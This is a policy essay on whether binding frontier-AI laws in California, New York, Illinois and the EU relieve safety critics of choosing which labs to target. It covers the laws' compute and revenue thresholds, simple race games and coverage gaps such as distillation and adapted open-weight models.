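# Industry-wide regulation as a way out of choosing which AI labs to criticize

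## The choice critics face and the laws offered as a way out

The common-rule argument is that binding rules for the whole artificial intelligence (AI) industry free critics from choosing which developers to criticize. It matters most to people who want AI developed safely but have little money and few staff to examine the companies building the most capable systems. These companies, known as labs, include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Until 2026 no American law in force required any of them to publish a plan for preventing catastrophes, so pressure on individual companies was one of the few ways outsiders could change what they did. Laws in California, New York, Illinois and the European Union now set, or will soon set, duties for every developer above a certain size, and the argument depends on such laws.

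### One report to write

Suppose an advocacy group has enough money for one investigation this year. It could examine a careful lab, meaning one that has relatively strong published safety practices and tends to respond to criticism, or a laggard, meaning one whose safety practices or disclosures fall clearly below those of its peers.

A group that can write only one report on an AI lab will find a careful lab the easier subject, because it has published more material to check and some of its employees will probably read the report and may act on it. But if the group persuades that lab to delay a release for further testing, the lab's competitors do not have to wait. Customers, recruits and legislators also read about the faults of the company that disclosed them and hear nothing about companies that disclosed little. Investigating a less careful lab would address the worst practices, where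 a modest improvement might prevent the most harm. However, the group would have fewer documents to work from, and the company may never reply. The report could still reach a regulator or a large customer, but the group cannot count on that.

Zach Stein-Perlman, a critic of the labs' safety practices, faced a version of this choice when he wrote *Asks for Anthropic*, a list of requests to the company. He thought Anthropic was the best of the leading labs on safety, and he chose it because it was "most likely to listen to me". He noted that a list for any other lab would have included most of the same requests and many more. He wanted Anthropic to let outside auditors test its models before release, to stop lobbying against good policy and to be more open about its security. He later marked one request as done, a program that rewards outsiders for reporting flaws in the models.

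Zac Hatfield-Dodds, an Anthropic employee, replied at length that many of the requests were impossible to carry out, partly because AI safety had no established auditors or audit standards yet. He added that a loud minority made the community around AI safety by far the most hostile environment he spent time in, and that he understood why many colleagues kept out of public discussion. Criticizing a responsive lab can therefore make the people who respond less willing to do so, a risk that does not arise with an unresponsive lab. Others in the thread replied that a company taking such risks on everyone's behalf owed the public a clearer account of its decisions. One of them had lost faith in corporate self-governance after hearing too many assurances about what went on behind the scenes, and now looked to governments instead. Two and a half days after posting, Stein-Perlman added that the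 list was fine but that publishing it had been a poor use of everyone's attention.

People also disagree about which labs count as careful. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of AI laws from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, cites a tracker that grades companies on the safety commitments they made at a summit in Seoul in 2024. Anthropic got a B–, and the other leading labs got a C or worse. That supports ranking Anthropic first, but a B– is weak evidence that any company is careful in an absolute sense. The blogger ratorthodox, in *Anthropic Is Not Your Friend*, argues that the company looks good mainly because people compare it with the other labs, and that prominent safety researchers have strong incentives not to criticize it in public. *Opinionated take on EA and AI Safety*, a post on a forum for effective altruists, suggests two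 possible incentives: some advocates hope to work at a lab one day, and a major funder of the field has personal ties to Anthropic. Another post there, *What could be more topical on the EAF*, calls the company's governance weak, opaque and open to influence from investors, and finds no clear account of how Anthropic would decide to stop building larger models.

The motives in these posts are conjecture, but they matter to the advocacy group's decision, because a group with tactical reasons for not criticizing the careful lab may find it hard to tell those reasons from personal ones. A company's good reputation can also do harm if it leads legislators to think rules are unnecessary.

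### The veto of SB 1047

According to the common-rule argument, the group could instead spend its year working to pass and enforce a law that every developer has to obey. The careful lab would then not lose ground to rivals by complying.

California's legislature passed a bill of this kind, Senator Scott Wiener's Senate Bill 1047, in 2024. It would have required safeguards from developers of large models and from the companies that supplied their computing power, and created a state Board of Frontier Models to oversee the work, according to the Office of the Governor of California's *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024). Developers would have had to put safety protocols in place before training began, hire independent auditors every year and be able to shut a model down completely. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* adds that penalties could have reached 10 percent of the computing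 cost for a first violation and 30 percent for later ones.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024. He objected that it singled out large, expensive models whether or not they were used in high-risk settings, and that it could give the public a "false sense of security", the Los Angeles Times reported in *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). He then commissioned a group of experts to recommend a different approach. Exactly a year after the veto, he signed Wiener's narrower successor, SB 53, which Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes as the first law of its kind in the country. SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026. Despite Newsom's objection, it kept a test based on model size, and it added a revenue test for its heaviest duties.

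### What the American laws require

These laws measure a model's size by the computation used to train it, counted in floating-point operations (FLOPs), which are single arithmetic operations on a computer. SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's online archive of AI legislation as *California SB 53* (2025), defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a foundation model using more than 10^26 operations. A foundation model is a general-purpose model trained on broad data and adaptable to a wide range of tasks. The total includes the original training run and any later modifications by the developer, such as fine-tuning. A frontier developer counts as large if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year.

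The central duty falls on large frontier developers. Each must write, publish and follow a frontier AI framework, a document describing how it assesses and limits catastrophic risk. The statute lists ten topics for the framework, among them the company's thresholds for dangerous capabilities, its use of outside assessors, its protection of unreleased models from theft and its handling of risks from models it uses only internally. Catastrophic risk has a narrow meaning. It is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have done one of the following:

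- given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carried out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evaded the control of its developer or user.

The legislature largely let each company decide what to put in its framework. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report from the American Enterprise Institute, defends mandatory transparency as the right starting point for a technology that changes too fast for detailed rules to keep up.

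Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a new model. Smaller developers must include basic facts such as the release date and intended uses, and large ones must also summarize their risk assessments. Frontier developers must report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Large developers must also regularly send the office confidential summaries of the risks from internal use. The law bars materially false statements about catastrophic risk and protects certain employees who report dangers. Only the attorney general can sue for the civil penalty, which can reach $1 million per violation, and the penalty clause names only large frontier developers.

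California's legislature justified all this with an argument close to the common-rule one. In the statute's findings, it noted that the major developers already published frameworks voluntarily but not all of them reported enough, and concluded that reporting had to be mandatory and standardized.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Its final text, in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), copies California's thresholds and most of its publishing duties but shortens the deadline for incident reports to 72 hours. It also creates an office within the state's Department of Financial Services, which can write further rules. A large frontier developer must file a statement with that office identifying itself and its main owners before developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state.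 The office will publish a list of the companies that have filed, so outsiders can see which developers acknowledge that the law covers them.

Illinois followed with SB 315, which Governor J.B. Pritzker signed on July 6, 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. It too takes effect on January 1, 2027, though the duty to publish a framework starts a year later. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that Illinois is the only one of the three states to require annual independent audits. These also begin in 2028. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* bars auditors from having a financial interest in the developer, gives them access to unredacted documents, and requires the company to publish a redacted copy of their findings. The audit covers compliance with the statute's publishing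 and framework duties, so a company with a weak framework could still get a clean report if it had followed that framework.

### What the European Union requires

The EU's AI Act also covers smaller models. It places basic duties, such as technical documentation and a copyright policy, on providers of general-purpose AI models, which are roughly equivalent to foundation models. Heavier duties apply to general-purpose models with systemic risk. The European Commission, the EU's executive, describes systemic risks as risks of large-scale harm from the most advanced models at any given time, or from other models with an equivalent impact. *Article 51* of the Act presumes that a model is capable enough to pose systemic risk once its training has used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American figure. The Commission can change that threshold and can also designate a smaller model as posing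 systemic risk.

Under the provisions quoted in *GPAI models*, providers of these models must test them, including by deliberately trying to make them misbehave, assess and mitigate systemic risks, and report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office. They must also keep the models secure. The Act gives little detail on how to do this. The detail is in the Code of Practice, which companies can voluntarily sign and follow to show that they meet their duties. A company that declines to sign is still bound by the Act and, under the passage in Eduverse's *General-purpose AI models*, must demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance" to the Commission unless it follows an official European technical standard.

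The Commission's enforcement powers took effect on August 2, 2026. The Commission can now demand to evaluate a model, restrict its sale in the EU and fine its provider, wherever the provider is based, as The Next Web reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. Refusing a request for information is itself an offense. *Article 101* sets the maximum fine.

| Law | Whom it binds | What they must publish or report | Who enforces it | Maximum fine |
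|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 (since January 2026) | Developers of models above 10^26 operations; main duties only above $500 million in revenue | Framework; report on each new model; incidents within 15 days | State attorney general | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Same thresholds | As in California, but incidents within 72 hours; ownership statement | State attorney general; Department of Financial Services for the ownership statement | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
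| Illinois SB 315 (from January 2027) | Same thresholds | As in New York, with the framework and a yearly audit from 2028 | State attorney general; emergency management agency for the ownership statement | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| EU AI Act (enforceable since August 2026) | Providers of general-purpose models; heavier duties presumed above 10^25 operations | Technical documentation and copyright policy; for systemic-risk models, also serious incidents | European Commission | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

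The fines differ more than the duties do. For a company with $10 billion in annual revenue, a single EU fine could reach $300 million. To reach the same sum, California's attorney general would have to prove 300 separate violations and win the maximum penalty for each.

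## The argument that a common rule removes the choice

The common-rule argument rests on five premises:

1. The rule reaches every developer that matters.
2. It demands conduct that laggards would not choose for themselves.
3. Officials enforce it alike against every developer it covers.
4. Advocates can win it without singling out companies.
5. Its text does not favor some developers over others.

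The conclusion is that critics should campaign for rules and need not choose targets.

If any premise is false, advocates can still face the choice of which labs to criticize. A capable developer outside the rule would still need watching. If the rule requires only what laggards already do, their conduct won't change, and neither will the case for criticizing them. If officials enforce the rule unevenly, someone would have to point out the violations they ignored. Advocates who can win a law only by publicizing one company's failures have already picked a target. If the law's wording suits some developers, critics have a reason to ask who shaped it.

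Even if all five premises hold, the conclusion does not quite follow. A law sets a minimum, and critics may want more than that from some companies. They also have to decide what to do until the law takes effect. In California, SB 53 took effect fifteen months after the veto of SB 1047. Many prominent people believe that campaigning for rules is the best use of critics' time, but that does not imply that critics can stop comparing companies, and few prominent people believe they can.

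### Who says what about rules and critics

The Institute for Government's *UK–EU future relationship* defines a level playing field in trade policy as common rules that stop businesses in one country from undercutting rivals in another, for example on workers' rights or environmental protection. Supporters of SB 53 applied the phrase to competing AI developers. While the bill awaited the governor's decision, Senator Scott Wiener's office noted in *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING* that Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had already made voluntary safety commitments, and said that SB 53 "codifies these voluntary commitments to establish a level playing field".

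Anthropic (2025) had used similar words when it endorsed the bill on September 8. The company argued that without a law, labs with increasingly powerful models could face growing incentives to cut back their safety and disclosure programs to compete. It said the bill would create "a level playing field where disclosure is mandatory, not optional". Neither statement mentions what critics should do.

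Anthropic also said that the bill would formalize practices that it and many other leading developers already followed. This is in some tension with the premise that the rule demands conduct laggards would not choose. For a company that already publishes a safety framework, the law mainly makes it harder to stop, and any larger change has to come from companies that publish little. Anthropic conceded that the computing threshold might miss some powerful models and that developers should have to give more detail about their tests. In June 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, calling for mandatory testing by qualified third parties and for the government to be able to block the release of dangerous models. He still thought transparency had been the right place to start, but no longer thought it was enough.

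Max Tegmark, who founded the advocacy group Future of Life Institute, told Axios in March 2026 that AI companies had stalled meaningful regulation for years, and that the race might not have escalated if they had pushed to turn their voluntary commitments into law. "All of [the AI labs] succumb to the incentives," he said in Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows*. He still singled out Anthropic as the most striking case because it had talked the most about safety, though there might seem to be little point in singling out one lab if incentives explain what they all do.

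His institute also grades the companies individually in its AI Safety Index. As reported in Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), Anthropic came first with a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind got a C, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. The reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause development near specified danger thresholds. The highest-graded company retreated along with the others, which is decent evidence for Tegmark's view of the incentives, though it did not lead him to stop grading them.

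Other supporters of regulation name companies just as freely. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that regulations shape what markets reward, but objects to giving Amodei so much say over them while Anthropic is winning the race. PauseAI names Anthropic in the title of *The Anthropic saga exposes AI's regulatory black hole*, which calls for binding national rules and a global treaty.

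The claim that pressing single companies is misdirected appears mostly on forums where AI safety advocates discuss strategy. One commenter considers it futile for activists to ask a business to do the right thing alone, because it would lose to its competitors and the problem would remain almost as bad. A longer post argues that investors and suppliers of computing power force every leading developer to maximize profit, so attention to the companies' internal safety policies is mostly wasted. Both writers still judge companies. The commenter thinks the best test of a lab is whether it pushes the government toward regulation, and is disappointed with Anthropic by that standard. The post asks for more scrutiny of lobbying. Critics who took this advice would focus on companies' political conduct, but they would still have to choose which companies to criticize.

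Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wants an international ban on further steps toward superhuman AI, comes close to the futility claim in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*. He writes that impeding one executive, researcher or company does not change where AI is heading, because others would buy the same chips and make the next discovery. But he is arguing against violence, not criticism, and in the same essay he attacks Elon Musk's plan for the AI model Grok by name.

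### Two developers and a safeguard

The idea that no company can hold back alone describes a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by acting selfishly, whatever the other does, yet both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) applied the term to "Pacing the Frontier", a statement signed by more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies. The signatories wrote that competitive pressure kept any single lab from slowing down. According to Fortune (2026), they included Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and they asked the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown in case one became necessary.

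Suppose two developers, A and B, each decide whether to keep a costly safeguard, such as a month of outside testing before every release. The invented numbers below represent how well each company does overall, counting both its profits and its own exposure to accidents.

| | B keeps the safeguard | B skips it |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps the safeguard | A gets 2, B gets 2 | A gets −3, B gets 4 |
| A skips it | A gets 4, B gets −3 | A gets 0, B gets 0 |

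Skipping the safeguard dominates for A, meaning that it is A's better option whatever B does. If B keeps the safeguard, A gets 4 by skipping and 2 by keeping. If B skips, A gets 0 by skipping and −3 by keeping. B faces the same payoffs, so both skip and get 0, although both would have preferred that they both keep the safeguard and get 2 each.

Suppose a law penalizes skipping the safeguard. The companies will weigh the expected penalty, which is the penalty's size multiplied by the chance of having to pay it. Once this exceeds 3, it outweighs the gain from skipping in both cases, and keeping the safeguard dominates. Both developers then get 2 and pay no penalty, which gives each of them a selfish reason to support the law. The weaker the enforcement, the larger the penalty has to be. If officials catch one violation in ten, it has to be worth more than 30.

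An expected penalty below 2 doesn't change what developers do, because each is still better off skipping the safeguard whatever its rival does. Between 2 and 3, both companies keeping the safeguard and both skipping it are outcomes that can last, and the result depends on what they expect of each other. Skipping gains a company only 2 if its rival keeps the safeguard, which is less than the penalty, but avoids a loss of 3 if the rival skips, which is more. Each company therefore does what it expects its rival to do.

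A more elaborate race model, in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), has the same three ranges. Its deterrent is the risk that a company loses all its winnings by developing unsafely. If companies can only be always safe or always unsafe, both choose unsafe development when that risk is below about 52 percent and safe development when it is above about 92 percent. Between those figures, they can settle on both being safe or both being unsafe. Whether a law with a modest penalty works may therefore depend on whether companies trust each other to comply.

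The small game can also represent criticism aimed at one company. Suppose bad publicity would lower a careful lab's payoff by 4 if it skipped the safeguard, while a laggard is indifferent to bad publicity. The careful lab now keeps the safeguard and gets −3, and the laggard skips it and gets 4. Without the criticism, both would have skipped it and got 0. The criticism preserves one safeguard, which may benefit the public greatly, but it also gives the laggard an advantage. A law with an expected penalty above 3 would have led both labs to keep the safeguard without giving the laggard that advantage.

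Anthropic has already acted on similar reasoning. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the company's revised safety policy separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic promises to "strive to advance" the industry-wide recommendations but does not commit to following them unconditionally. The previous version of the policy presented some of them as commitments the company would meet by itself.

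This argument depends on the payoffs, and there are reasons to doubt them, since restraint sometimes benefits a company. Axios reported that Anthropic's app rose to the top of Apple's download charts in the days after the company refused to let the US military use its models for autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance. This was one episode, and downloads are not the same as revenue, but it is hard to reconcile with a loss of 3 every time a company holds back alone. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026), a review of research, cautions that existing models focus too heavily on winner-take-all arms races. Advanced AI might support several successful developers, and shared testing or profit-sharing schemes could make cooperation more attractive.

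The payoffs could also be less favorable to a law than the invented ones. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) uses a race in which, each round, two companies get 1.0 apiece if both develop safely and 2.0 apiece if both develop unsafely. If only one is unsafe, it gets 2.4 and the other gets 0.6. Unsafe development earns a company an extra 1.4 whatever its rival does, so an expected penalty above 1.4 per round would make safe development the better choice in each round. But the companies would then earn half as much per round as they would if both developed unsafely without a penalty. They would benefit only if restraint spared them a large enough risk of ruin later. Executives who doubted that risk would have good reason to fight the law, even if it bound their rivals equally.

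Companies may also restrain themselves without any law. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that continually choose how fast to develop AI. Once the more advanced firm's capabilities outrun progress in safety, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. If the danger is low, racing is an equilibrium, meaning that neither firm gains by changing course alone, and the firms cannot sustain joint restraint. If the danger is intermediate, they can settle into either racing or restraint. If it is high enough, racing is no longer an equilibrium but a strategy of restraint still is, because each firm fears the disaster itself.

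In their model, restraint is harder to sustain when firms can hide new capabilities for a time, because a firm that speeds up can build a bigger lead before its rival responds. A disclosure law might therefore help even if its fines are small, by letting companies see sooner that a rival has sped up. SB 53 only partly does this, because competitors cannot see the confidential summaries that developers send the state about models they use internally.

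### A third developer outside the law

The two-developer game assumes that the law covers every developer. A three-developer version adds C, which operates where the law does not apply, and defines each developer's result as the average of its results against the other two.

C faces no penalty, so it skips the safeguard. An expected penalty above 3 still makes A and B keep theirs. A and B each get 2 from competing with each other and −3 from competing with C, an average of −0.5, while C gets 4. With no law, all three would have skipped and got 0, so a law that binds only A and B leaves them worse off. They have a reason to oppose it, move beyond its reach or ask for it to cover C. With C skipping, A and B can also sustain mutual restraint only if the expected penalty exceeds 2.5, whereas previously anything over 2 could have been enough.

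How much this matters depends on how strong C is. If C accounts for a share *w* of the competition that A faces, A's result under the law is 2(1 − *w*) − 3*w*, or 2 − 5*w*, which is above zero when *w* is below 0.4. A small developer outside the law would therefore barely affect the other two, but one that supplied half of the competition would lead them to oppose the law. The premise about reach requires a law to cover the serious competitors, but not every developer.

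The burden of the safeguard also matters. A loss of 3 might fairly represent a long pause in development, but publishing a safety framework burdens a large company much less, and a foreign rival gains little by not publishing one. So under SB 53 as it stands, the outside developer is a limited problem for the companies that comply.

It would be a bigger problem for the rules some people now want. In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argued that companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models. By November, Amodei's proposed principles for legislation included a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build ever more capable successors, according to *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Rules like these would directly slow the companies they bind. Anthropic had argued in June that a pause by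 a single lab would only change who leads the field (Quartz, 2026), and the same could be true of a pause by every lab in a single country. American labs and policymakers fear losing the lead to China this way, according to Axios.

The public's gain from a law that leaves one developer out is separate from the companies' gain and depends on the kind of risk. If each developer adds its own risk of accidents, safeguards at two of the three are a real improvement. But some dangers depend on the most advanced system anywhere. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, only the leading firm's distance ahead of safety progress affects the chance of disaster, so if C were in the lead, restraint by A and B would not lower that chance. Yudkowsky goes furthest, arguing that a ban on superhuman AI has to work everywhere because data centers in a single permissive country would be enough to produce it.

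### Three meanings of "equally"

A law can treat developers equally by applying the same text to all of them, imposing the same burden on each or reducing the risk from each by the same amount. A law can be equal in one of these senses and very unequal in another, and supporters of common rules do not always say which they mean.

A simple disclosure rule, for example, would require every developer to publish, before releasing a model, what dangers it tested for, what it found and what it did about them. A careful lab already publishes most of this, while a laggard publishes nothing.

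The rule has the same text for a careful lab and a laggard, but that does not by itself create a level playing field. The OECD's *Competitive Neutrality Toolkit*, a guide to fair competition from an organization of mostly wealthy countries, says that both the regulatory framework and its enforcement should keep the field level for all enterprises, whatever their ownership, location or legal form. Officials could still enforce a uniform text unevenly. A careful lab's long report gives them many statements to check, and they may find errors in it more easily than they notice tests that a laggard should have mentioned but did not.

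A common rule burdens some labs more than others from the start. Suppose a careful lab has twenty people testing models and writing reports and needs one more to meet the rule, while a laggard has none and must hire ten. The laggard's extra cost is ten times as large, and larger still relative to revenue if it is the smaller company. Some opponents of safety laws think this benefits established companies. Up to a point, supporters should want this difference, because if both labs had to spend the same additional amount, the careful lab would still be at a disadvantage from paying for safeguards that its rival avoided.

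A common rule can also burden the careful lab more than the laggard. SB 53 holds large developers to their own frameworks, so a company with many specific promises has more ways to break the law than one with a few vague promises. The careful lab in the example would spend less on compliance but might be more likely to face a penalty. This would be a serious flaw in the two-developer game, because the expected penalty has to exceed 3 for each company, and a vague framework could bring the laggard's expected penalty below 3.

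The effect on risk is the least equal of the three. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a new model from the careful lab has a 1 percent chance of causing serious harm, and one from the laggard a 5 percent chance. The careful lab already does what the rule asks, so its figure stays at 1 percent. The laggard might start testing properly to avoid publishing an embarrassing report, and cut its figure to 3 percent. But it could also comply by truthfully reporting that it ran no tests, had no findings and took no action, which would leave its figure at 5 percent.

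Which of these happens depends largely on who reads the report. Senator Wiener's office pointed out that the EU has companies disclose their safety plans privately to a government agency, while SB 53 requires less detailed disclosures but makes companies publish them, for accountability. Under a public rule, customers, journalists and advocacy groups can see that the laggard ran no tests and pressure it to change, but they have to name it to do so. Even if they succeed, the laggard's next model is still three times as likely as the careful lab's to cause serious harm, so a critic concerned with risk has reason to keep singling it out even when both companies obey the law.

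## Developers below the computing and revenue thresholds

How a common rule measures size partly determines whether it covers every developer that matters. California, New York and Illinois use the same two thresholds, 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue, so a developer below them in one state will generally be below them in all three. The EU's threshold is lower and more flexible.

### What counts toward each threshold

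SB 53 counts operations separately for each model. Under the text in AGORA, reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for good results) counts toward the total, as fine-tuning does. Suppose a developer trains a model with 9 × 10^25 operations, just below the threshold. If it then uses 2 × 10^25 more for reinforcement learning, the total reaches 1.1 × 10^26 and the model becomes a frontier model.

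The statute does not mention experiments that help a company design a model but do not become part of it, though these can use a lot of computing power. *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*, by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI development, cites media reports that OpenAI used most of its computing in 2024 for experiments rather than for final training runs or running finished models.

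A company with enough chips can cross the computing thresholds quickly. A contributor to the forum discussion *My picture of the present in AI* estimates that 200,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips can perform about 4 × 10^20 operations a second, and that training uses about 40 percent of that capacity. At that rate, a developer would pass the EU's threshold in about 17 hours and California's in about a week.

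The revenue test combines the developer's gross revenue with that of any business that controls it, is controlled by it or shares its controlling owner, whether or not the money comes from AI. Alphabet's advertising revenue therefore counts toward the total for its subsidiary Google DeepMind. Money from investors does not count as revenue. Because the test uses revenue from the previous calendar year, a frontier developer whose revenue first passes $500 million during 2026 becomes a large frontier developer in January 2027.

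| Subject | Frontier developer with $500 million or less | Large frontier developer |
|---|---|---|
| New frontier models | Publishes basic facts | Also publishes summaries of its risk assessments |
| Critical safety incidents | Reports them to the state | Reports them to the state |
| Public statements | Must not mislead about catastrophic risk | Also must not mislead about following its framework |
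| Employees who report dangers | Must not retaliate | Also provides an anonymous internal channel |
| Safety framework | No duty | Publishes and follows one |
| Risks from internal use | No duty | Sends the state confidential summaries |
| Civil penalty under SB 53 | None | Up to $1 million per violation |

Although a smaller frontier developer faces no civil penalty, an employee who suffered retaliation could still sue it.

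The EU presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses systemic risk, whatever the company's revenue. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), a legislative analysis of the California bill, quotes a summary of the factors the European Commission can consider when it designates a smaller model as posing systemic risk. They include the model's number of parameters, amount of data, training cost, capability test results and reach, for example whether it has at least 10,000 registered business users. A scientific panel can also alert the Commission to a risky model below the threshold. No California official can bring a smaller model under SB 53 in this way.

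### How many models are above 10^26?

Published accounts disagree on how many models exceed the computing threshold. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* puts the number at zero and describes the threshold as several orders of magnitude above current training runs. The United States Studies Centre's *Landmark laws for AI transparency* counts three models, which its chart labels as OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4. The Carnegie Endowment (October 2025) reported that outside analysts put only a few models above the threshold, including recent ones from OpenAI and xAI.

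Brookings is almost certainly wrong, because Epoch AI estimates that xAI used 4.6 × 10^26 operations to train Grok 3, and classes this as one of its more precise estimates. Epoch AI also lists 33 models, none later than mid-2025, that used at least 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold.

The count of three is plausible but uncertain. Epoch AI's list puts GPT-4.5 at 6.4 × 10^25, below the threshold, but a comparison in *How to update if pre-training is dead*, another forum discussion, implies a figure between 3 and 6 × 10^26. When a company publishes too little to calculate the computation directly, Epoch AI estimates it from the model's test scores, and those estimates are off by a factor of 2.2 on average. An error of that size could put GPT-4.5 on either side of the threshold. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 is a possible fourth model, since Epoch AI's range for it runs from 5 ×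 10^25 to 2 × 10^26. At least two models had probably crossed the threshold when Newsom signed SB 53, and perhaps four had.

Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, chair of the committee that reviewed the bill, seemed to remember it differently. She told a hearing in August 2026 it was no secret that no company had met "the thresholds in the legislation" when it passed, according to the transcript in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2026). Mission Local took her to mean the thresholds for reporting an incident. But she went on to describe the law's narrow definition of loss of control as a secondary problem, which suggests that she had first been talking about which companies the law covered. If so, her remark is hard to reconcile with the estimate for Grok 3, which came out seven months before the bill was signed.

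The question matters less for the leading labs now, because their models have grown. *Model size scaling in 2023-2031* gives a figure of about 1.3 × 10^27 operations, thirteen times the 10^26 threshold, for a 2026 model that is probably Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. Epoch AI projected from past trends that about 30 models would exceed the threshold by the start of 2027, and more than 200 by 2030.

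Critics still can't be sure whether SB 53 covers a particular smaller developer, because the law does not make companies publish how much computation they used. They have to rely on the lab's own statements or on outside estimates. Bauer-Kahan told the hearing that it was unclear whether anyone was complying. New York's public list of developers should help from 2027, at least for companies that file.

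The choice of threshold affects which of the three companies that failed the Future of Life Institute's safety index would be covered. xAI is above both the EU and American thresholds. Mistral appears to be above only the EU's, based on Epoch AI's estimate of 2.1 × 10^25 for its Large 2 model. DeepSeek may be below both, because the forum discussion of pre-training puts a 2025 version of its R1 model at about 3 × 10^24. These figures are for models from 2024 and 2025, and both companies may have trained larger ones since. Still, size alone could have kept two of the three lowest-graded companies outside the American laws. The Carnegie Endowment noted that DeepSeek's models fell below California's threshold even though US government testing had found them far easier to hijack or jailbreak than similar models from OpenAI and Anthropic.

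### A rich lab with nothing to sell

Suppose a lab has raised $5 billion from investors, sells nothing and has begun a training run of 3 × 10^26 operations. The training run makes it a frontier developer, but because it has no revenue, it is not a large frontier developer unless a company with more than $500 million in revenue controls it.

SB 53 does not require the lab to write a safety framework or tell California about risks from its internal work. The lab has to publish basic facts about a model only when it makes the model available to others, so the public may learn nothing about a model it keeps for its own research. The lab still has to report critical safety incidents, but the law sets no penalty if it doesn't.

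The gap for labs above the computing threshold but below the revenue threshold is hard to defend. Revenue is a reasonable rough measure of whether a company can afford to comply, but a lab that can pay for a training run this large can also pay a few people to write a safety plan. In the EU, the lab's lack of revenue would not matter once it put the model on the market.

### A rich company just under the line

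Suppose a company with $50 billion in revenue trains its best model with 9 × 10^25 operations. If it has never started a training run above the computing threshold, it is not a frontier developer, whatever its revenue. If it has trained a model above the threshold before, it is still a frontier developer, but its framework and published reports have to cover only frontier models, so it can release the new model without covering it in either. The law's protection for employees is broader. Staff responsible for catastrophic risks can report such dangers from any of a frontier developer's foundation models, including those below the threshold.

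Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) concludes that OpenAI very likely trained GPT-5 with less computation than GPT-4.5 because it had concentrated on improving a smaller model after the initial training. If Epoch AI's figure for GPT-4.5 is right, GPT-5 was below the threshold in California's SB 53 when it was OpenAI's newest flagship. The law was not yet in force, and OpenAI probably used less computation for efficiency rather than to avoid regulation.

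Brookings reports a worry that companies will deliberately stay just below the threshold. That seems unlikely for the leading companies, because they would have to give up most of the computation they now use in order to avoid publishing documents that many of them publish anyway. A company some way behind them would give up less and might decide it is worthwhile.

### A cheap copy of a stronger model

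A developer can also train a model on the outputs of a stronger one, a technique called distillation. Suppose training the new model takes 3 × 10^24 operations and training the stronger one took 10^27. On the plain wording of SB 53, only the first figure counts, because the statute adds up the training of the developer's own model and does not mention the training of a model it learned from. The new model could have many of the stronger one's abilities and still be at 3 percent of the threshold.

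A leading lab can do the same with its own models. It would remain a frontier developer, but the smaller model would not be a frontier model. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, compact versions of larger models, were probably below even the EU's threshold. The Commission could designate such a model if tests showed it was capable enough, whereas California would have to change its law.

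At the August hearing, Kyla Guru, who manages policy on cyber threats at Anthropic, called distillation a huge threat. She said attackers now break an operation into small steps, give the simpler ones to less capable open-weight models, and return to a frontier model to finish. Anthropic has a commercial interest in stopping others from copying its models, but the tactic she described would be a reason to worry about smaller models regardless of who made them.

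### A company that alters someone else's model

An open-weight model is one whose developer publishes its trained parameters, so anyone can run or alter it. Suppose one company releases such a model after training it with 2 × 10^26 operations, and a second company uses 5 × 10^25 to adapt it. The adapted model is above the threshold of 10^26 if the two amounts count together. But SB 53 defines a frontier developer by the computation that the developer itself has used or intends to use, and the second company has used only half the required amount. On that reading, neither company has to publish a report on the adapted version.

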